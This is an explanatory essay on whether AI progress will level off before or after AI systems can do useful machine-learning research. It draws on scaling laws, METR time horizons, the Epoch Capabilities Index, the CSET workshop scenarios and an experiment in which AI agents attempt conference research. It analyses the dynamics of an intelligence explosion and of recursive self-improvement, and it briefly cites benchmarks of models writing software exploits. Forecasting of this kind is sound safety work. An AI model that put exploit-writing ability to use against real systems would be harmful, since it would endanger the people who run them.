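# Whether AI progress will level off before or after AI systems can do useful machine-learning research

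## What the question asks and why the order matters

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve them by adding computing power (compute), data, money and the work of researchers. Each input may bring smaller gains as a company adds more of it, or its supply may grow more slowly. If that happens on a large enough scale, progress reaches a plateau, meaning that yearly gains in what the systems can do fall by a lot and stay low, though they need not fall to zero. Meanwhile, AI systems are doing more of the research that goes into their successors. The research threshold is the level of ability at which their work measurably speeds up AI progress.

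Nobody knows when AI progress will level off or when AI systems will be able to do useful machine-learning research, but a lot depends on which happens first. Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI, but this feedback loop can't start until systems are good enough to do useful research. If progress levels off before then, further gains depend on what human researchers and new data centres can still deliver. If it levels off afterwards, the loop will already be running and might carry progress past the point where human effort alone would have stalled, though the loop might also fade. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs, is a much stricter condition than a measurable speedup.

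Neither a leveling off of AI progress nor the arrival of useful AI research is likely to have a sharp date. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes some version of the loop in which AI improves AI as already operating. A model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of self-amplifying improvement at a stability boundary of the whole research system, which need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence. AI systems therefore become useful for research gradually, and people can reasonably disagree about when they count as useful.

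### How companies make language models more capable

A company first pretrains a language model by feeding it a vast body of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each next word well. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code, and training makes whatever led to a success more likely. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that improvements increasingly come from this kind of work after pretraining.

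Finally, a company can use more inference compute by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1 model made this approach prominent in late 2024. In Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely retells an example from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, in which letting a program think about a poker hand for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a favourable case. On the technical benchmark that OpenAI chose for o1, each equal gain in score multiplied the compute needed by roughly the same factor, so each gain took far more compute than the last.

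That pattern is called diminishing returns, because each further unit of an input brings a smaller gain than the one before. Lynch, a research scientist at MIT's FutureTech Lab, told MIT Sloan that the laws which predict model performance have "strongly diminishing returns". Progress can still continue at a steady rate if the input keeps multiplying. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds one point to some score. A company that multiplies its compute by ten each year gains a point a year. If it can only manage a threefold increase, it gains about half a point that year, even though each tenfold increase would still add one point. Slower growth in an input can therefore produce a plateau without any new technical obstacle.

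Two uses of compute affect the order of events. Companies use training compute to train models and experiment compute to test research ideas before committing to them. A large staff of AI researchers would be of limited use without experiment compute.

Companies also get more out of the same chips through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach a given ability with less computation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. A company that uses four times the training compute of the reference year, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute.

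Chan and colleagues use recent estimates that software improvements alone double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months, or a little over sixfold a year. If that is right, effective compute would keep growing fast even if companies stopped adding chips. But the figure probably overstates what software contributes by itself, because compute grew rapidly over the same period and some improvements help much more at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the yearly gain from software would likely be smaller.

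### What the measurements measure

Judging whether progress has levelled off requires a way to measure it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed one measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way. The paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

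The time horizon is often misread. It describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long a model can work alone. It also averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The measurements are also rough. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

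The same author warns that a time horizon does not convert directly into a research speedup. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes more human work. So a steep horizon curve is decent evidence against a plateau in software skill, but it doesn't by itself show where the threshold for useful research lies. The measurement is also nearing its upper limit. Since May 2026, METR has marked values above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks.

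The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It estimates the relative difficulty of the benchmarks from models that were tested on several of them, so that a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. The index can therefore compare old and new models even after the best ones have reached the top of any single test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Anthropic keeps an internal version that includes many of its own tests. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the company's system card.

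### Four outcomes

A plateau can come before or after the research threshold, and it can be shallow or deep. Take a made-up case in which AI systems are two years short of the threshold at the present pace. A shallow plateau that halves yearly gains puts the threshold four years away. This is a delay, and the loop can still start once the slower gains have added up. A deep plateau that leaves a tenth of the present gains puts the threshold twenty years away, and in practice the loop then waits for a new method or a new supply of inputs. (Some people think that a very large number of copies of a levelled-off model could do the work instead.)

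If the threshold comes first, the cause of the plateau matters as much as its depth. If progress slows because companies can no longer hire enough good researchers, automated researchers would fill the gap, and a shallow plateau might hardly show in the measurements. If it slows because compute for experiments has run short, automated researchers would need the same scarce chips as everyone else. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on how much this would limit them mixed. A deep plateau could also follow the threshold if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows. In that case, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would start and then fade. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows for this outcome, for instance because companies cannot scale up feedback and evaluation fast enough at the quality required.

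Even a strong loop presumably ends in a plateau somewhere, so its height matters as well. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the textbook equation for growth with a ceiling. If A is capability, k a growth constant and K the ceiling, then

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K). Growth runs at 90% of its full rate when A is a tenth of the ceiling, and at 50% when A is half the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost indistinguishable from a plain exponential, so data from that part alone can hardly show whether the ceiling is fifty times the present level or thousands of times. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting curves with a ceiling to its own data, since small differences in early measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Steady progress so far gives some support to the view that AI will reach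 the research threshold before progress levels off, but we can't use it to estimate when the plateau will come.

### From Good's argument to the reports of 2024

The idea of the loop is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore build a machine better than itself, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine that already exists. It gives no reason to expect that people will build one before their own methods stop producing progress, so it leaves open which will happen first.

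In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all getting disappointing results from their next large models (Tech Brew, 2024). Employees told The Information that OpenAI's model Orion improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had long championed larger models, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Much of this reporting relied on unnamed sources, and Sutskever by then ran a rival company with far less money to spend on scaling, as Lovely pointed out in Obsolete.

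If the reports were right, Lovely wrote, companies might be stuck with base models (the product of pretraining) only marginally smarter than those already public. He asked whether such models could still automate scientific and technical research "given enough cycles", that is, whether something like o1 on top of GPT-4o would be enough if the price of compute fell by many orders of magnitude. He left the question open, but argued that a system that outdoes human experts cannot set off an explosion in capabilities if it costs a billion dollars to do a day's worth of tasks. He thought it increasingly likely that the first AI systems capable of advanced research would cost more than the people they replaced. If so, a system could pass the research threshold in the laboratory years before it made economic sense to run a thousand copies.

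Lovely expected capabilities to keep improving, but more slowly. That slowdown did not come, at least on software tasks. METR wrote in January 2026 that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At least one other prediction of a plateau also failed. The reports may still have been accurate about pretraining. Companies could also improve capabilities through reinforcement learning and by having models compute for longer when answering, so progress continued even if one method levelled off.

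### Why experts still disagree

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that the participants reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Those with strong views fell into two camps, which kept talking past each other because they pictured the research process differently.

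The workshop report sets out four such pictures:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the work, the boost to productivity goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then far beyond, and faster progress clears each obstacle soon after it appears.
- **Fizzle.** Automation grows in the same way, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities plateau early.
- **Amdahl's law.** This rule from computer science limits the speedup of a whole process by the parts that stay slow. If AI did four fifths of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times faster and no more.
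- **Expanding pie.** Progress keeps calling for new kinds of contribution that only people can make, so they stay central even if the pace is high.

In the fizzle scenario, capabilities level off even though research becomes highly automated, so the order of the two dates does not settle everything.

Evidence may not settle the disagreement in advance, because each camp can explain results that seem to go against it. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blamed the software tools and thought better ones would fix the problem. When AI takes over another batch of research tasks, those who expect fast progress count it as a step towards full automation. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were the easiest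 to specify and check, and that the hard ones remain.

The workshop took place more than a year ago, and automation has advanced considerably since. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes people at OpenAI and Anthropic, concluded in September 2026 that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible. They also acknowledge a lack of data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, and this is where the Amdahl picture and the explosion differ. Toner and colleagues say it would help to observe whether human researchers keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do as it takes over parts of their work. The companies hold most of the records that could show this, and they publish them voluntarily and incompletely.

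## What counts as a plateau in AI capabilities

A claim that AI has reached a plateau can mean any of four things. Compute or data may be bringing diminishing returns. Companies may be adding compute, data or money more slowly than before (an input slowdown). A benchmark may have run out of questions that the best models get wrong, so scores stop rising even if the models improve. Or the models may have stopped improving. A large and lasting fall in yearly gains is what matters for the feedback loop, and a complete stop is the extreme case. Diminishing returns and input slowdowns can cause such a fall, but they can also continue for years without causing one. Flat scores on an exhausted benchmark are not evidence for or against such a fall.

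A slowdown in inputs, lower returns per dollar and an end to growth in ability are easy to confuse. In November 2026, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published a report by a panel of 12 experts, who concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covered it for The Next Web under a headline that described scaling as "running out of road". The data shortage is an input slowdown, and the high cost of compute concerns returns per dollar. But the panel expects progress to continue through smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so it is not claiming that ability has stopped growing.

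### How slower inputs alone can produce a plateau

During pretraining, engineers track the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as training compute grows, and researchers usually describe the relation with a power law:

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to data. L₀ is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not perfectly predictable. The reducible loss, L − L₀, is proportional to C^(−b).

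If the exponent b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), a cut of about 11%. Doubling the compute cuts it by 3.4%. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase. Returns diminish steeply, but equally so everywhere on the curve, so this can't explain why progress would slow in one year rather than another.

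How much the reducible loss falls each year depends on how fast compute grows. A company that multiplies its training compute by five every year cuts the reducible loss by about 7.7% a year. If growth drops to 1.5 times a year, the yearly cut falls to about 2%, even though each doubling of compute still cuts the reducible loss by 3.4%. Halving the reducible loss would take nearly nine years at the faster rate and 34 years at the slower one. A researcher who plotted reducible loss against compute on logarithmic scales would see the same straight line throughout and could miss the plateau.

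The chip supply has already gone through a milder version of this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute followed the same path, the yearly cut in the example would fall from about 8.6% to 4.5%. Progress in measured capabilities did not slow in those years, though. The formula assumes a fixed training method, but companies kept finding better ones.

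Other inputs also have shrinking returns, such as the number of copies of a model that a company runs in parallel on the same problem. The futurist Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help a company get through many problems faster but help much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. He concedes that he has less experimental evidence than he would like.

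### Why a small fall in loss can be a large gain in ability

Loss does not directly measure ability, so even a 2% cut in loss may matter. In November 2026, OpenAI published its base models' loss on a fixed sample of company code that it had held back from training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and that GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in written steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Models began to solve long-standing open mathematics problems consistently at around 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those values.

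Part of the explanation is that the loss is an average over all tokens, many of which are easy. Suppose one token in a hundred is the step on which a proof or a program depends, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.016, a fifth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the model has become far more useful. Errors also add up over long tasks. If a single mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, and raising that accuracy to 99.9% lets it finish 90%.

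Greater spending also brings diminishing returns. CSET reported that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-generated programs from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would bring about 80%, and a trillion dollars only 90%. But record pass rates had already exceeded all of these figures, because users had found more inventive ways to use existing models. CSET added that a fairly small improvement may be enough to produce a valuable or risky capability.

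A more intelligent model can also be less useful. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, thought that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept mostly using a rival company's model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists some of the metric's weaknesses that OpenAI itself acknowledges. For example, reasoning in written steps raises ability without lowering the loss, and nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach, so we can't tell how much reducible loss is left. The drop from 0.99 to 0.91 removed 8% of the reducible loss if the floor is zero, and 16% if it is 0.5.

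### Three predictions and what became of them

In 2022, CSET predicted that training compute could not keep growing at its earlier rate for long. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012, an increase of about fivefold per year. CSET expected growth to slow because training was expensive, chips were in limited supply, and communication between processors became congested in very large training runs. It thought the slowdown might already have begun.

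This was a prediction about inputs, and CSET said explicitly that abilities could still improve. It was early but perhaps not wrong, since additions of computing capacity surged in 2023 and only then dropped to 2.5-fold growth. That figure counts all new AI chips, so it is a rough comparison with the largest training runs. CSET was less accurate about the consequences. It thought better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute, and it expected researchers to turn to more specific applications. Instead, general-purpose models have improved faster since 2024 than before.

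In 2023, in the first essay of a series on diminishing returns in machine learning, Brian Chau argued that AI progress in general was slowing or close to slowing, and that its methods had stagnated or likely would within ten years. He gave artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost) less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2043. His evidence in that essay was about hardware. He argued that programmers had already made the large, one-time gains from writing low-level instructions specifically for machine learning. He also cited an estimate that a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) cost about $300 million to train, and that one ten times larger would cost about $30 billion.

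Chau therefore inferred a plateau in ability from diminishing returns and rising costs. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026. That 48-point gain is twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It is too early to check his longer-range predictions, but the slowdown he thought was close or already under way did not happen.

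The reports in November 2024 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" concerned the returns to pretraining. The AI critic Gary Marcus had coined the phrase in 2022. People at OpenAI and other researchers told The Information that companies were running out of good data, and that using AI-generated text instead made the new model resemble older ones. Lovely, in Obsolete, distinguished the claim about pretraining from the broader claim that deep learning as a whole had hit a wall.

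OpenAI's loss figures provide partial evidence on whether AI progress has plateaued. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. At that rate, another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years, so the disappointment of 2024 probably had a real basis. From February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

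The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the same figures as confirming that pretraining has not levelled off. That is a fair reading of the figures for 2026, but less so for the three years before. All the figures come from one company and one collection of code, and more code in the training mix could lower them without making a model much better at other tasks. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the speed-up mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

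AI capabilities kept growing in 2025 even though pretraining brought small gains. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that neither several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's nor a large expansion of reinforcement learning had produced a very large jump. Yet METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024.

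### How reasoning models changed the trend

Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The method let a company get much more out of a base model it already had. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model with the same base, less than four weeks later. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140. The best non-reasoning models took about a year to gain that much. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 138, well below the 143 that o1 had reached two months earlier.

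Epoch AI then tested whether progress had really sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that the team built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index that it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The team fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The first three were a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line with at most one bend, which the team placed using a statistical criterion. The other five could only stay straight or curve upwards. They ranged from a slight logarithmic speed-up, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

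A flexible curve nearly always fits old data well, so the team judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of a series, predicted the later part and measured the errors, then added one more observation to the earlier part and repeated the process. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months. To test how sensitive the rankings were to particular data, the team also dropped single observations or blocks of a tenth of the data, and kept as a contender any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Its broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models or only the main releases of three large companies.

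On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across those three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves also predicted individual measures well, so the results don't show whether progress shifted once to a faster steady pace or is still accelerating. They also don't show which change was responsible, because companies expanded reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same few months that models began to write out their reasoning.

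WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. None of the eight curves bends gradually towards a ceiling, so the study is a good test of whether progress accelerated or stayed steady, but only an indirect test of a plateau.

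The public index has since kept rising at its faster pace. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the record scores of reasoning models have risen linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Scores rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 169 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an average of about 16 points a year.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to the week of that result, gives about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the score is at the top of the range. The comparison is slightly rough because Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method, which moved strong models' scores by about one point on average. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

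### What would show a real plateau

A flat score on a single test can no longer show a plateau, because the best models can get close to the maximum score on a test within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, give the example of Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. No later model can improve on that by more than two percentage points, however good it is at mathematics.

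ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym. To someone who followed only ExploitBench, progress in this field would appear to stop, because its scores can't go above 100%. Scores can also stall below 100% when a test contains faulty questions. Of the four benchmarks that Epoch AI's reviewers were recently able to judge, they rated three as flawed.

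For evidence of a plateau to be convincing, record scores on a broad index would have to fall below the earlier trend and stay there for about a year, across several releases and more than one company. At the same time, new models would have to make little progress on hard tests that still have many unsolved questions.

Even a complete stop in AI progress would take a while to show in Epoch AI's index. If no model beat Claude Fable 5.2, the record score would fall below the index's trend line in about April 2027 and below the bottom of the 90% range in about August, assuming the line and the range keep rising at their present rates. If yearly gains instead fell by three-quarters, the record would leave the range after about a year. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it could also miss faster gains on unreleased models. Anthropic's internal scores have suggested such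 gains at least once.

One disappointing release would be weak evidence of a plateau. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, discusses the opposite case, in which a single model seems to jump ahead of the trend. The jump may be a fluke, or the company may be catching up with its rivals. The company may also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which brings future gains forward but can't continue at that rate. Progress would then slow after the jump even if the longer trend had not changed.

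Plateaus would be easier to identify with measurements that don't run out of hard questions. Loss on unseen text is one candidate, but its lowest achievable value is unknown, so a flattening curve might reflect the limits of the text rather than those of the models. Records of real work are another, especially now that METR's tasks are too short to measure the best models reliably. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines OpenAI's data on its internal tasks. The length of task on which AI succeeded 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. It was still growing, though, and staff may hand over messier tasks as models improve, which would make progress look slower. But a long flat stretch in such records would be better evidence of a plateau than a flat benchmark.

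Users' impressions are poor evidence of a plateau. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes an analysis by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Across the whole site, that share rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, because newer models gave better answers as people's standards rose.

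Companies could also cause a plateau deliberately. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. If they kept to such an agreement, progress could level off without any technical obstacle, and observers could not tell why from the curves alone.

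## What counts as useful machine-learning research by AI

Whether AI systems can do useful research depends on which part of research they have to do. A researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment that could answer it, writes the code, runs it, interprets the results and decides what to try next. The people interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) described their work as a loop like this. They spent much more time implementing hypotheses than thinking of them, but both were crucial. They expected AI to automate engineering before it automated the search for ideas.

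That prediction has held up so far. It also means that the share of working hours AI takes over is a poor measure of how close AI is to doing research, because a system could do nearly all the coding, and so save most of the hours, without ever choosing a worthwhile experiment.

### Which parts AI does now

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a leading AI company into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results, and communicating. It lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls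 its ratings quite subjective.

OpenAI has used these categories to sort its researchers' requests to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that use had grown in every category between January and August, but that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents succeeded without human help. The table combines its figures with others from the same data, published in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

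| Work at OpenAI | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap. Agents did best at monitoring work that people had already set up. They did worst at writing code that serves a model to customers, even though models do very well on programming benchmarks. A likely reason is that a benchmark comes with a clear specification, whereas this code has to fit into a large system whose requirements nobody has fully written down.

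OpenAI also asked its staff where the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. According to the Russian report, post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas, though models had helped carry them out. Pretraining researchers had worked out some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than AI at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

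AI now does a good deal of the coding, running and analysis of experiments, though its reliability is uneven. It also helps design them. People still choose the research questions and decide what to do next.

### Four thresholds

"Useful research" could refer to any of four levels of ability, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Assistance: AI makes researchers faster, but people do or direct every step.
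- An automated coder: given a description of an experiment, AI writes the code, fixes it and runs the experiment without help. People choose the experiments and interpret the results.
- A directed researcher: given a question, AI designs its own experiments, interprets them, changes course when they fail and returns a result that other researchers can build on. People still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.
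- An autonomous developer: AI builds a successor better than itself, from the choice of research directions to the final training run, with no human involved.

None of these is the same as the research threshold, which depends on whether AI measurably speeds up progress. Good enough assistance might pass it, while an automated coder might not if people can't keep up with its output. Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude began writing more of the company's code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

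Passing the strictest threshold would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either. Naam, writing on the blog Noahpinion, expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each round may bring less than the one before. He sees real progress so far in making researchers more productive and in using powerful models to train smaller ones.

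### An agent that could do the engineering but not the research

An experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between an automated coder and a directed researcher. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. In this setup, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. The agent couldn't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

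One question was whether researchers can break down and control a language model's personas, meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, by changing the model's internal numbers. For the other, the agent had to design a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The detector had to raise an alarm when a model became materially less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the correct answers for that data.

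Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for the model's own computation, separate credits for chips to run experiments, and full access to the web. They could start helper agents, check their remaining time and money at any point, and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents did better than the team's colleagues had predicted, since nine out of eleven had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

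The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches, but the agents went wrong afterwards. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it saw some positive results from the first, disregarded the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours on the basis of small tests and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, an inference that Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called "a huge leap".

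The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, so the papers became more cautious without becoming more interesting. The agents also stopped with most of their money unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235.

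Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own agent software. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for the approach it finally chose. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding and using a real-world dataset, but it again made no novel contribution.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Agents may do better on questions that need less creativity, or if they can give up instead of having to produce a paper. I would not put much weight on the exact scores, but bias alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the agents abandoned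 their ideas early and left time and money unused. On a small academic project, Opus 4.8 met the threshold for an automated coder but not the one for a directed researcher.

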